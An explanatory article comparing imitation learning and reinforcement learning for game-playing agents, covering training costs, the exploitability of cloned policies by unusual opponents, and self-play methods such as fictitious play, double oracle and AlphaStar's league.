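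The labeller that Magne and colleagues built for NitroGen needed no paid players, but it works only on videos that show a gamepad. The OpenAI method works on any video of a game, but contractors have to record new play for each game because the labeller has to learn how that game responds to each key.

Free video is also spread very unevenly across games. Magne and colleagues' dataset covers more than 1,000 games, but only 91 have over 100 hours of video and 15 have over 1,000 hours.

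### Generals.io at three budgets

Generals.io is the best game for comparing the methods, because related teams have trained an agent that imitates human play, another that starts with imitation and improves through self-play, and a third that learns from scratch.

| Agent | Starting point | GPU time | Cost at $2.60 an hour | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone (2025) | 16,320 human games | 3 hours | $8 | Beat mediocre players |
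| Clone plus self-play (2025) | The clone | 36 more hours | $94 more | Beat the clone in 73.6% of games |
| Self-play from scratch (2026) | Random moves | 672 hours | $1,750 | Beat the 2025 agent in 22 of 23 games |

The clone is by far the best value. For $8 and some free replays, it learned to play well enough that many casual players would struggle against it. Self-play took 12 times as long as cloning and gave a clear improvement. The agent trained from scratch needed 17 times the GPU time of the whole 2025 project and is the only one of the three that plays better than the best humans.

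The 17-fold difference does not isolate the effect of using human games, because the 2026 agent differed in other ways too. Straka and colleagues did not train a version of it that started from human games, so we can't tell how many of the 672 hours a clone would have saved.

### What a faster simulator is worth

The simulator from 2025 peaked at 8,800 turns a second on a 64-thread machine, and its replacement at 42.8 million on a single H200, a slightly newer GPU than the H100. The final agent's training consisted of about 39,000 rounds, each with 262,144 turns on each of four GPUs:

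$$262{,}144 \times 4 \times 39{,}000 \approx 41 \text{ billion turns}$$

The old simulator would need 54 days to play these turns on one machine, and the new one would need 16 minutes on one GPU. Both figures assume that the simulators run at peak speed throughout, with moves chosen at random rather than by a network.

In a benchmark with 256 games running side by side, the new simulator plays 2.5 million turns a second on one GPU. The training run took seven days and averaged about 68,000 turns a second across four GPUs, because nearly all the time went into running and updating the network. The simulator speeds up with more games, and training used 512 per GPU, so simulation took at most a tenth of a second of each 15-second round.

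The old simulator would have needed about eight of those 64-thread machines to keep pace with the same seven-day run, plus time to move data between them and the GPUs. So although the new simulator is 4,900 times as fast, it saves only those machines and the transfer time. Once simulation takes up a small share of the run, speeding it up further saves almost nothing.

Most commercial games are far from that point. The classic example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, in 2019. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe training 12 agents side by side. Each agent needed 16,000 matches running at once, on the equivalent of 150 processors with 28 cores each. That comes to 53 million core-hours for all 12 agents over 44 days, just to run the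 game.

Writing a fast simulator takes skilled work, but one person can now do it. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes a program for the official doubles format of Pokémon battles, which an independent researcher coded with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Yu's battle engine plays a typical turn in 0.08 milliseconds, compared with 2.0 for Pokémon Showdown, the fan-made simulator that most researchers use. Yu's engine can also return all the likely results of a turn, with their probabilities, in about one millisecond. Estimating them by replaying the turn 256 times in Showdown takes about 500 milliseconds and is less accurate.

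Checking such an engine also takes work. In Yu's first comparison with Showdown, 6 of 500 turns came out differently, which revealed four bugs. The project keeps more than 600 artificial scenarios and over 500 recorded battles to catch new ones.

### How far the price of reinforcement learning has fallen

The famous projects of the 2010s needed a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero ran over a trillion search simulations in its first three days of self-play, or 4.5 million per second, assuming a game of Go lasts about 150 moves. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 program, for ten months. AlphaStar's 12 agents each used 32 third-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) for 44 days, or about 405,000 TPU-hours in total.

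These figures are hard to compare with recent ones because the games and chips differ. Stratego allows a better comparison, because two teams trained programs for it a few years apart. DeepMind's DeepNash, published in 2022, did not reach the level of the best humans, but the later Ataraxos did.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100s for 7 days, then 4 for 4 days |
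| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3.0–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

Sokota and colleagues calculate that their self-play training cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's. It used about 1/30 as many games, and each game cost about 1/17 as much. The reduction in games comes from a better learning method. The lower cost per game has several causes, including a simulator written to run on GPUs and training on only the most informative moves, which cut the time per round by a factor of 2.5. Part of the saving per game comes from better hardware, because the comparison prices DeepNash's older chips at 2025 rental rates.

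The factor of 500 is rough, because it relies on a DeepNash researcher's recollection of how long training took and covers only the final run of each program. But it is so large that no plausible correction would change the conclusion. By 2025, a university group could pay for a superhuman Stratego program from an ordinary research budget.

PokaiTrainer cost even less, but it plays only at the level of a good amateur on Showdown's public ladder. Its self-play took about 250 hours on L40S GPUs, and training took another 15 on an A100. At the H100 price, those hours would cost about $700, and an L40S is cheaper than an H100. Each L40S also served 48 processes that played battles on CPUs, which adds about 12,000 process-hours.

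Yu's network first learned to copy the 2.56 million decisions in 122,804 human games from Showdown. Yu did not compare this with a run that began from random play, so the saving from these free replays is unknown.

### Paying for search during play

Training uses computing power once, but a program that searches ahead also uses it for every move. The 2026 Generals.io agent, which plays without search, chooses a move in 32 milliseconds on a laptop without a GPU, well within the game's half-second turns.

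Ataraxos does search, and Sokota and colleagues measured what different amounts of search cost and how much they help:

| Moves looked ahead | Simulated continuations | H100 time per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.004 seconds | 2095 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.26 seconds | 2169 |
| 40 | 200 | 0.50 seconds | 2189 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1.26 seconds | 2218 |

The full search uses about 300 times as much computing as no search and adds 123 Elo points, enough to win about 67% of games against the version without it. The smallest search in the table gives 60% of that gain with a fifth of the computing. The ratings for the search versions are uncertain by 15 to 50 points either way, so the differences between neighbouring rows could be partly due to chance.

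In a game where Ataraxos makes 300 moves, the full search takes about six minutes of GPU time, which costs 27 cents. Training consisted of 208 billion moves, and searching for 1.26 seconds on each would have taken 73 million GPU-hours and cost about $190 million. Ataraxos therefore chose its training moves directly from the network and searched only in real games. AlphaGo Zero and PokaiTrainer also searched during training, because their networks learn from the results of the search.

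More search is not always worth the extra time. PokaiTrainer usually took 2.7 seconds per decision on an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU. Yu also tried a version that took 23 seconds. It won 45 of 75 best-of-three sets on the public ladder, compared with 44 of 75 for the faster version.

### When each method is cheaper

If a game has a fast simulator but no public replays, reinforcement learning is likely to be cheaper than paying people to record demonstrations, as long as the game has a clear winner and does not take far more training than Generals.io. One run like the Generals.io agent's costs $1,750, or about $9,200 with the project's other experiments included. At the $20 an hour estimated for OpenAI's contractors, those sums would buy 88 and 460 hours of play, which is little data for a complicated game. OpenAI's Minecraft clones needed more than 5,000 hours, which would cost more than $100,000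 at that rate, before they began to build crafting tables, one of the first steps in the game.

If the game has plenty of replays but only runs at normal speed, cloning is much cheaper, because a trial-and-error run as long as the Generals.io one would take centuries of play. Developers can run many copies of a slow game at once, as DeepMind did with StarCraft II, but then they must pay for tens of thousands of processor cores.

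A fast simulator does not help much if the first reward is too hard to find. In Minecraft, collecting a log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even for a player already facing a tree. A random policy that attacks half the time would need about $2^{61}$ actions on average to collect one log. At 42.8 million actions a second, that is about 1,700 years. When Baker and colleagues tried reinforcement learning from scratch in Minecraft, the agent never learned to collect logs reliably, while their clone learned to do so from video. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem with a curriculum like the one for Generals.io, but somebody has to design it.

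When both replays and a fast simulator are available, the choice depends on how strong the program has to be. A clone is enough to give ordinary players a reasonable game. Vinyals and colleagues trained theirs on 971,000 StarCraft II replays, and it ranked above 84% of human players before any reinforcement learning. Raising that to above 99.8% took nearly all of AlphaStar's 405,000 TPU-hours.

Self-play also takes more computation to improve a program as the program gets stronger. After 32 rounds of training, Yu ran eight more, and the new version won 50.8% of 1,024 games against the earlier one, which is no measurable gain. Four rounds with a deeper search, each using 1.6 times as much computation, raised the win rate to 54.5%, but the advantage had disappeared by the sixth round.

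## Why a copied policy loses to opponents missing from its data

A clone that plays well enough against ordinary players can still lose badly to someone who plays unlike anyone in its recordings. The clone's own mistakes can lead it into situations missing from those recordings, though training on enough games makes such mistakes rare. But an opponent can deliberately create these situations in every game, even if the clone has made no mistake.

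### A game with one odd move

In an example game, the opponent moves first and has two options. The usual move leads to a draw. After the unusual move, the other player (the defender) must choose among ten replies, of which one leads to a draw and nine lose. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1.

Suppose one odd move wins unless the defender answers with the only safe reply out of ten. Strong defenders know that reply, so the move gains nothing against them. If the strong opponents in the recordings never play it, a clone of the defender has no example of how to answer it. The simplest kind of cloning counts how often the expert made each move in each situation and copies those frequencies. Where it has no examples, it gives every move the same probability. This clone finds the safe reply 10% of the time, so an opponent who always plays the odd move beats it in 90% of games. Ten million more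 recordings of the same kind would not help, because the odd move would be missing from them too.

By the usual measures, the clone predicts every recorded move as well as possible and scores exactly what the expert scored against the recorded opponents.

When an opponent plays a move that never appears in the recordings, a neural network would not choose evenly among the ten possible replies, because its training on similar positions affects its choice. This could help or hurt, and it is impossible to tell which from the recordings. Ten versions of the game, each with a different safe reply to that move, would produce identical recordings, so a method that learns only from recordings would end up with the same policy in all of them. That policy's probabilities for the ten replies add up to 1, so at least one reply has a probability of 10% or less. In the version where that reply is the safe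 one, the policy loses at least 90% of the games in which the opponent plays that move.

The argument assumes that the method has no information about who wins after each reply. A developer who can run the game could try all ten replies, but that is reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

### Matching the expert's score and matching the expert's defence

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, studied a program that recommends an action to each player, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The program learns from recordings of a good earlier version, the expert. If all the drivers follow its advice, it only has to serve each of them as well as the expert did. Its shortfall is the *value gap*:

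$$\text{ValueGap} = \max_i \bigl( J_i(\text{expert}) - J_i(\text{copy}) \bigr)$$

where $J_i$ is the total reward that player $i$ can expect. But drivers can ignore the advice if another route suits them better. The most that any one player could gain by doing so, while the others obey, is the *regret*, which is the same idea as the Nash gap.

For a player who deviates in some way $\phi$, the gain against the copy splits into three parts:

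$$J(\text{copy},\phi) - J(\text{copy}) = \bigl[J(\text{copy},\phi) - J(\text{expert},\phi)\bigr] + \bigl[J(\text{expert},\phi) - J(\text{expert})\bigr] + \bigl[J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{copy})\bigr]$$

In the toy game, $\phi$ is the odd move, and the parts have these values for the opponent:

| Part | Value in the toy game |
|---|---|
| How much more the deviation earns against the copy than against the expert | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
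| What the deviation gains against the expert | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| The ordinary difference in value, with no deviation | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Training on recordings can shrink the last part. The second part depends only on the experts, and nobody can gain by deviating if they play an equilibrium. The first part depends on how the experts would have responded to the deviation, which the recordings may not show.

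Tang and colleagues proved that the value gap is no harder to control with several players than with one. If the copy's average error in the experts' situations is $\epsilon$ and a game lasts $H$ moves, cloning keeps the value gap within a constant multiple of $\epsilon H^2$. Inverse reinforcement learning, which also trains by playing the game, keeps it within a constant multiple of $\epsilon H$.

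Matching the experts' behavior does not guarantee low regret. In one constructed game, the copy reaches every situation and takes every action exactly as often as the experts do, yet the regret grows in proportion to the game's length $H$. If one player deviates at the start, the game enters a state that the experts never visit. The experts would have handled it well, but the copy may not, and the deviating player can profit from this for the rest of the game.

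Practice in a simulator does not solve this either, although it helps a clone recover from its own mistakes. Suppose the experts visit every state with frequency at least $\beta$, and one player's deviation on a single move changes the result by at most $u$ if the experts play the rest. Tang and colleagues showed that the regret gap (the copy's regret minus the expert's) can then be on the order of $\epsilon u H/\beta$, both for cloning and for inverse reinforcement learning. If reaching a state takes ten unusual moves in a row, each with probability one in ten, $1/\beta$ is at least ten billion.

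A small value gap is enough against players who never react strategically, such as many computer-controlled enemies.

### Concentrability: how far an opponent can leave the recordings

Requiring the experts to visit every state is stricter than necessary, because an exploiter will only go to some of them. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) replaced this requirement with a *concentrability coefficient*. For each state, they divide how often a best response to the copy would reach it in games against the expert by how often the recorded players reached it. They then add the two players' largest ratios.

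In the toy game, the best response to the copy plays the odd move every time. The ratio for the position after that move is 100 if the recorded opponents played it in 1% of games, and infinite if they never played it.

For two-player zero-sum games with equilibrium experts, Freihaut and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{NashGap} \;\le\; C \cdot \frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A|\,\log^2(2|S|/\delta)}{N}}$$

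Here $C$ is the concentrability coefficient, $\gamma$ the discount, $|S|$ the number of states, $|A|$ the larger of the two players' action counts and $N$ the number of recorded games. The Nash gap in this formula is the sum of both players' possible gains. If $C$ is ten times as large, the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many games.

The proof has four steps:

1. An exploiter cannot gain anything against an equilibrium expert, so whatever it gains against the copy comes from differences between the copy and the expert.
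2. The size of this gain is limited by how much the copy's probabilities differ from the expert's in the situations that the exploiter reaches.
3. The recordings only control these differences in the situations that the experts reached. Multiplying by $C$ converts one into the other.
4. In the experts' situations, the copy's error shrinks with the square root of the number of games.

If $C$ is infinite, the formula gives no guarantee, and no method that uses only recorded games can provide one. Freihaut and colleagues proved that for every such method, there is a game with an infinite coefficient in which the expected Nash gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, even if the method knows exactly how each move changes the state. In Tang and colleagues' earlier example, a learner that knew the rules could steer back to states that the experts had visited. Freihaut and colleagues' construction prevents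 this because every combination of the two players' actions in the crucial state leads to a different state.

### Opponents who play badly on purpose

As the recordings grow, the coefficient approaches another that depends only on the experts and counts only the states that a best response to them could reach. Freihaut and colleagues therefore expected cloning to work when each expert's policy is the only best response to the other's. A small change to the toy game shows why this condition is not enough. Suppose the safe reply now wins 0.1 points for the defender instead of drawing. The odd move is then a mistake against an expert, so the only best response is the usual move, which leads to states the recordings cover. But an opponent who plays the odd move against the copy still wins 90% of games and gains 0.89 points per game on average.

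Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, call such moves irrational deviations because an equilibrium player would punish them. Their proof uses a game with three states. One player chooses between a state worth nothing to either side and a state where the two play a version of matching pennies (a guessing game) that favours the other player. Two experts never enter the matching-pennies state, so the copy has no data on it. For any number of moves $H$, some version of the game gives the copy a Nash gap of at least $(H-1)/60$, however many expert games it was trained on. For 100 moves, that is 1.65 points.

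Freihaut and Cevher's group showed that the decisive quantity is a larger coefficient, $C_{\max}$, which covers best responses to any policy the copy might end up with, not only best responses to the experts. Any method needs at least on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ recorded games to reach a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$, and plain cloning needs on the order of $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$. A better method using the same recordings therefore cannot improve on cloning's dependence on $\varepsilon$, though it might reduce the effect of $C_{\max}$.

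In practice, a developer usually cannot calculate $C_{\max}$ in advance. The researchers describe this as hard even for their 72-state grid game.

### When copying is safe

Bergerault and colleagues proved that copying experts exactly recovers the equilibrium if the experts visit every state. They adapted an example from Tang and colleagues to show that exact copying can fail if the experts miss some states. They also showed that computing the smallest Nash gap possible for a given copying error is, in general, about as hard as finding an equilibrium from scratch, even if the developer knows the whole game. The size of the error is therefore of little help in predicting the best result a developer could hope for.

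The safest case is a game in which every expert has a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the others do. A standard example is an auction with sealed bids in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is best, however the others bid. If all $n$ players' experts play dominant strategies, then

$$\text{NashGap} \;\le\; \frac{2n\,\epsilon_{\text{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

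where $\epsilon_{\text{BC}}$ is the average difference between the copy's and the expert's probabilities in the experts' situations, for the player with the largest difference. With two players, a discount of 0.9 and an error of 0.001, the gap is at most 0.4, while the largest possible gap is 20.

If the expert's strategy is dominant, it is still a best response to the copy, so an opponent trying to exploit the copy gains nothing by playing moves missing from the demonstrations. In the toy game, the usual move is not dominant, because the odd move does better against a defender who doesn't know the reply. Most competitive games, such as rock-paper-scissors, also have no dominant strategy.

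For the cases in between, Bergerault and colleagues measure how far a player's best response can move when the others' policies change slightly. If a copying error of $\epsilon$ can move it by at most $\delta(\epsilon)$, the bound becomes

$$\text{NashGap} \;\le\; \frac{2n\,\epsilon_{\text{BC}} + \delta(\epsilon_{\text{BC}})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

When players have dominant strategies, $\delta$ is zero. In the toy game, $\delta$ reaches its maximum of 2 even when the copying error is zero, because the opponent's best response jumps from always playing the usual move to always playing the odd one. Rewarding players for some randomness makes best responses change more smoothly, which should lower $\delta$.

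*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) studies the same problem in games with very many players, where each player reacts to the crowd as a whole. It also needs a smoothness condition, so it considers only policies that change gradually as the crowd changes.

Real positions often resemble each other, but the impossibility proofs treat an unvisited state as unrelated to the visited ones. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ratio between states with one between *features*, the numbers that describe a position to the learner. If unfamiliar positions have features similar to those of familiar ones, this ratio can be small even when the exploiter reaches positions missing from the data.

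They tested this on the 72-state grid game, a race between two players to the corner of a three-by-three board. The researchers gave the clone three different descriptions of the board:

| Description of the position | Fit to the recorded moves | Nash gap with more data |
|---|---|---|
| A separate entry for every position and action (288 numbers) | Perfect | Stayed high |
| Relative directions and distances (80 numbers) | Perfect | Stayed high |
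| Features learned by a small network (262 parameters) | Not reported separately | Fell to zero |

A network can sometimes generalise to cases missing from its data. But the network that used relative directions, which look like a sensible choice, failed even though it fit the recordings perfectly. A developer who looked only at the training error could not have told success from failure.

### Asking the expert about an exploiter's situations

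If an expert is available during training, it can show what to do in the situations missing from the data. DAgger asks the expert about situations that the clone itself reaches, which is not enough here because the clone may never reach the dangerous ones unless an opponent takes it there. Tang and colleagues' version, BLADES, asks about the situations that arise under every possible deviation, but there are far too many deviations to list. Even the small grid game has $4^{72}$, or about $10^{43}$, ways to choose one of four actions in each state.

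Freihaut and colleagues proposed MAIL-BRO, which only considers the opponent that would hurt the current copy most. It assumes access to an *oracle*, a procedure that always finds a best response. Each round has four steps:

1. The oracle supplies a best response to the current copy.
2. The copy plays against it, and the program picks one situation from the game.
3. The expert chooses a move for that situation.
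4. The program raises the copy's probability of making that move there.

The method returns one of the copies from all the rounds, picked at random, because the guarantee applies to their average. In the toy game, the oracle plays the odd move immediately, the expert supplies the safe reply, and the copy learns that reply over the following rounds.

Finding a best response requires knowing the rewards, which imitation was supposed to avoid. The same researchers' second method, MURMAIL, needs no rewards from the game. It trains the opponent by reinforcement learning with an artificial reward, the squared difference between the expert's and the copy's probabilities in each situation:

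$$\sum_a \bigl(\pi_E(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\bigr)^2$$

After the odd move, the expert plays the safe reply with probability 1, and the copy gives each of the ten replies 0.1. The reward is $0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.9$. After the usual move, the copy matches the expert and the reward is 0. The opponent therefore learns to play the odd move, which wins, even though the reward does not depend on winning. The program has no direct access to the expert's probabilities, but it can estimate the reward by asking the expert for two moves in the same situation.

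Freihaut and colleagues later reduced the number of questions to the expert with MAIL-WARM. For each state and each point in the game, it trains opponents only to reach that state at that point while the expert plays the other side. It then records the expert's moves against all these opponents and applies standard behavior cloning. Because it explores before copying, it does not need to train new opponents each time the copy changes.

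| Method | Needs a best-response oracle | Growth in expert answers as the target gap $\varepsilon$ shrinks | Extra answers needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | Yes | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 times as many |
| MURMAIL | No | $1/\varepsilon^8$ | 256 times as many |
| MAIL-WARM | No | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times as many |

None of these figures depends on the concentrability coefficient. MAIL-WARM's dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the best possible, because the number of answers must grow at the same rate as $\varepsilon$ shrinks even in a one-state guessing game. The algorithm's guarantee also includes the cube of the number of states times the cube of the number of actions. That product is about 24 million for the grid game, before a further factor for the game's length. This is the worst case, and a real game may need far fewer answers.

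Human experts could rarely answer so many questions, so these methods suit games in which a program can act as the expert. Viano and colleagues used perfect solvers for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. Their neural-network version, DQN-Explore-BC, rewards the exploring opponent for reaching positions with features unlike those it has already collected. It used 30,000 rounds of exploration for Connect Four.

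Another experiment tested whether an opponent making random moves would explore well enough. On a five-by-five grid, random exploration worked slightly better than the trained explorer. In a game where the exploiter has to make one particular sequence of eight choices to reach the weak spot, random exploration did poorly, while the trained explorer found the weak spot and the clone's Nash gap fell to zero.

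### Broader recordings and human mistakes

Developers who can't question an expert can look for more varied recordings. Freihaut and colleagues suggest using games from several different equilibria, but consider such data rarely realistic. When they tried it on the grid game, the clone's Nash gap shrank but did not disappear. One likely reason is that in all the equilibria, neither player lets the other reach the corner first.

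Bergerault and colleagues suggest adding games with imperfect play. To train a clone of the defender, these games need to show the opponent playing the odd move and the defender answering it well. If both sides play at random, the recordings cover the odd move, but the clone learns to answer it at random. *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (2022) proves more generally that a perfectly trained clone reaches the equilibrium when the data comes from equilibrium players, but only reproduces random play when the data comes from random players.

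Random games are more useful to a method that also learns from the results, because the results show that nine of the ten replies lost. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) trains policies for games such as Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker, from fixed collections of this kind, some of which cover nearly every situation. This is reinforcement learning from recordings, and the recordings must include who won.

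Collections of human games probably lie somewhere between equilibrium data and random data. People make mistakes and try strange ideas, so their games contain many positions that two perfect players would never reach. Filtering the games can remove this variety. Straka and Schmid kept only Generals.io games with at least one highly rated player, so their data can still include strong players answering weak or odd play. Requiring two strong players would remove many of those examples.

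Even a large collection of games will miss some moves, and an exploiter needs only one of them. Suppose a game has 1,000 unusual moves, each of which appears in one game in 10,000. About 195 of them would never appear in a collection of 16,320 games, the number that Straka and Schmid kept.

Human data probably makes a clone less vulnerable to odd moves than equilibrium data does, but human replies to those moves are unreliable, and the clone copies the wrong ones along with the right ones. The guarantees above assume demonstrators who play an equilibrium exactly, so they do not apply directly to clones of human players.

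### Measured results against exploiters

Few researchers have published win rates for opponents designed to exploit a cloned policy. The clearest test is the Connect Four experiment by Viano and colleagues. The first player in Connect Four can always force a win, so a flawless copy of the solver would win every game it started.

Connect Four has more than four trillion possible positions, too many to compute an exact best response, so the researchers built an approximate one, the exploiter. While the solver rates the exploiter's position as lost, the exploiter plays random inferior moves that do not lose immediately, to push the clone into unfamiliar positions. Once a mistake by the clone gives the exploiter a winning position, the exploiter switches to perfect play. The researchers also tested five opponents that choose moves using the solver's scores, with increasing randomness.

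| Opponent | Games won by the plain clone | Games won by the clone trained with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0% | 21% |
| Solver, least random | 0% | 32% |
| Solver, more random | 5% | 60% |
| Solver, more random still | 21% | 81% |
| Solver, very random | 40% | 92% |
| Solver, most random | 54% | 97% |

The last opponent chooses columns almost at random, yet the plain clone won only about half its games against it. A clone of perfect play can therefore be weak against bad players too, because they soon leave the lines that perfect players follow. The exploration method helped against every opponent, but it still won only 21% of its games against the exploiter. Neither network was carefully tuned, so better settings might raise the win rates of both.

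The problem occurs even in small games. In tic-tac-toe, which has only 765 distinct positions if rotations and reflections count as the same, a plain clone of perfect play was exploitable, while the clone trained with exploration was not.

Evidence on clones of human players comes mainly from Diplomacy. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, an exploiter trained against six copies of a policy learned from human games scored at least 54%, while an equal share among seven players would be about 14%. A second exploiter scored at least 42% against a clone of the project's search program. The researchers consider the search program itself almost certainly less exploitable than its clone, but training an exploiter against it directly required too much computation. Both scores are lower limits, so the difference between them does not show whether cloning humans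 or cloning a program produces a less exploitable policy.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) compares an imitation network with three versions improved by reinforcement learning. Two of the three were harder to beat than the imitation network for exploiters built from little data. The ranking was less clear against the best exploiters found.

Ordinary matches can hide such differences. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, a 2026 paper on the card game Legends of Code and Magic, describes agents that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against a learner trained to beat them. The paper attributes the difference to adding search during play, though its exact size is uncertain because the researchers trained only one such learner per agent. The paper also reports that copying an expert's moves more accurately did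 not directly make an agent stronger.

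## Why self-play agents can also lose to opponents they have not met

A clone has only the examples in its recordings. Self-play produces its own examples, tens of billions in some projects, but they all come from games between versions of the same learner. An opponent who plays in a way the learner never tried can still take it into unfamiliar positions. Training can also cycle, so that a policy forgets how to beat a strategy it used to beat easily.

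### How self-play goes in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best response to its latest policy cycles from rock to paper to scissors, beating its previous policy each time.

Real training moves in smaller steps, but these can circle too. In a simple model of self-play, each update raises the probability of moves that score well against the current policy:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a)\, e^{u_k(a)}$$

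Here $u_k(a)$ is the average score of move $a$ against the current policy $\pi_k$. Take the player who picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper scores +0.25 against this policy, scissors −0.25 and rock 0, so the update raises paper to 32% and lowers scissors to 19%. The new policy beats the old one on average. Its exploitability has nevertheless risen from 0.25 to 0.30, because a player who always chooses paper now gains 0.30 a game. Further updates give:

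| Updates | Most common move | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rock, 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | Paper, 61% | 0.40 |
| 9 | Scissors, 76% | 0.65 |
| 13 | Rock, 81% | 0.66 |

After 13 updates, each producing a policy that beat the previous one, the learner favours rock again and is much easier to exploit than it was at the start.

The two main remedies are to train against more opponents than the current policy and to change the update so that the policy stops cycling between strategies.

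### Fictitious play and double oracle

*Fictitious play*, which dates from 1951, trains the learner against all its past policies rather than only the latest one. In each round, the learner finds the best response to the average of those policies and adds it to the collection. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock and changing move whenever two moves are equally good, it plays paper twice, then scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on. After 30 rounds it has played rock 10 times, paper 11 times and scissors 9 times. A player who draws moves in those proportions has an exploitability of only 1/30, or about 0.03.

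The individual responses still cycle. Only their average approaches the equilibrium, as the theory guarantees for two-player zero-sum games. To play this average, a program must either pick one of the past policies at random before each game or train another network to imitate the average.

*Double oracle* chooses the opponents more carefully. It keeps a pool of policies and repeats three steps:

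1. Play every policy in the pool against every other and record the average scores.
2. Find the equilibrium of this smaller game, in which each player may only pick a policy from the pool.
3. Train a best response to that equilibrium mixture and add it to the pool. Stop if the response gains nothing.

If the pool starts with only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response gains anything against that, so the method stops.

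Nobody can compute exact best responses in large games, so *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) use reinforcement learning to train approximate ones. PSRO also allows other ways of choosing the mixture. Each policy added to the pool requires a full training run, and a complicated game may need a large pool before the mixture is hard to exploit.

Straka and colleagues describe all these methods as two nested loops. The inner loop trains one policy by RL, and the outer loop selects that policy's opponents. In plain self-play, the opponent pool contains only the current policy, so there is nothing to select.

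### AlphaStar's league and its exploiters

The best-known outer loop is the league that trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. It had 12 learners, all of which started from a policy trained on human games. Each regularly added frozen copies of itself to a shared pool, which grew to almost 900 players. The learners had three different jobs:

| Learners | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
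| 3 main agents, one for each StarCraft race | Past players in the league, and current main agents | Become strong against everybody |
| 3 main exploiters | Only the current main agents | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
| 6 league exploiters | All past players | Find weaknesses shared by the whole league |

A main agent met past players in proportion to how often they beat it, so most of its practice went into its hardest matchups. For example, if three past players won 60%, 30% and 10% of their games against it, it would meet them in those proportions. The exploiters did not need to be good all-round players. DeepMind periodically reset them to an earlier starting point, which encouraged them to find new specialised attacks.

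Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this system in a smaller setting, with one map and one race. A league of main agents alone reached a test Elo of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the main agents trained alone.

They also compared ways of choosing the main agents' opponents. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1519 against a fixed set of test agents, close to the 1540 for a mixture of self-play and past players and far above the 1143 for fictitious play. However, the plain self-play agent forgot more. Its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that included past players. The ratings hardly reflected this difference.

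Leagues take a lot of computation, and smaller ones can fail. Han, Xiong and colleagues (*TStarBot-X*, 2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's league at the Chinese company Tencent for one race, with learners that processed data at about 1/30 of DeepMind's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the rest of the league showed little variety. The exploiters are mainly meant to confront the main agent with strategies it would not otherwise meet, and they were failing to do this.

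Han and colleagues responded by dividing the human recordings by strategy and fine-tuning the starting policy on each part. Some exploiters then started from these specialists, and others continued training from past exploiters that still had weaknesses. The final agent trained for 57 days on 144 GPUs. It beat two players from StarCraft's second-highest league 11–0 and 13–0, and two from the highest league 7–0 and 4–1.

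### Regularising a single learner

The alternative keeps one learner and adds a pull towards random play. In the rock-paper-scissors model, this means raising the result of each update to a power below 1:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a) \;\propto\; \bigl(\pi_k(a)\, e^{u_k(a)}\bigr)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

With the strength $\alpha$ at 0.5 and the same starting policy, exploitability falls from 0.25 to 0.08 after 4 updates, 0.03 after 9 and 0.01 after 13. The policy still moves in circles, but they shrink each time.

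The pull leads to worse play in games where the best policy is not random. Suppose one move is worth 1 point and another is worth nothing. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the update settles on a policy that picks the better move only 88% of the time. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, it picks that move more than 99.99% of the time. Developers therefore start with a strong pull and weaken it during training, as was done for the Stratego program Ataraxos.

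Theory now partly supports this practice. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) contains the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play can approach a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. A regularised equilibrium is the equilibrium of a game that also rewards randomness. "Best-iterate" means that at least one of the policies produced during training gets close to this equilibrium. The last one may not, so a developer still has to find one that does.

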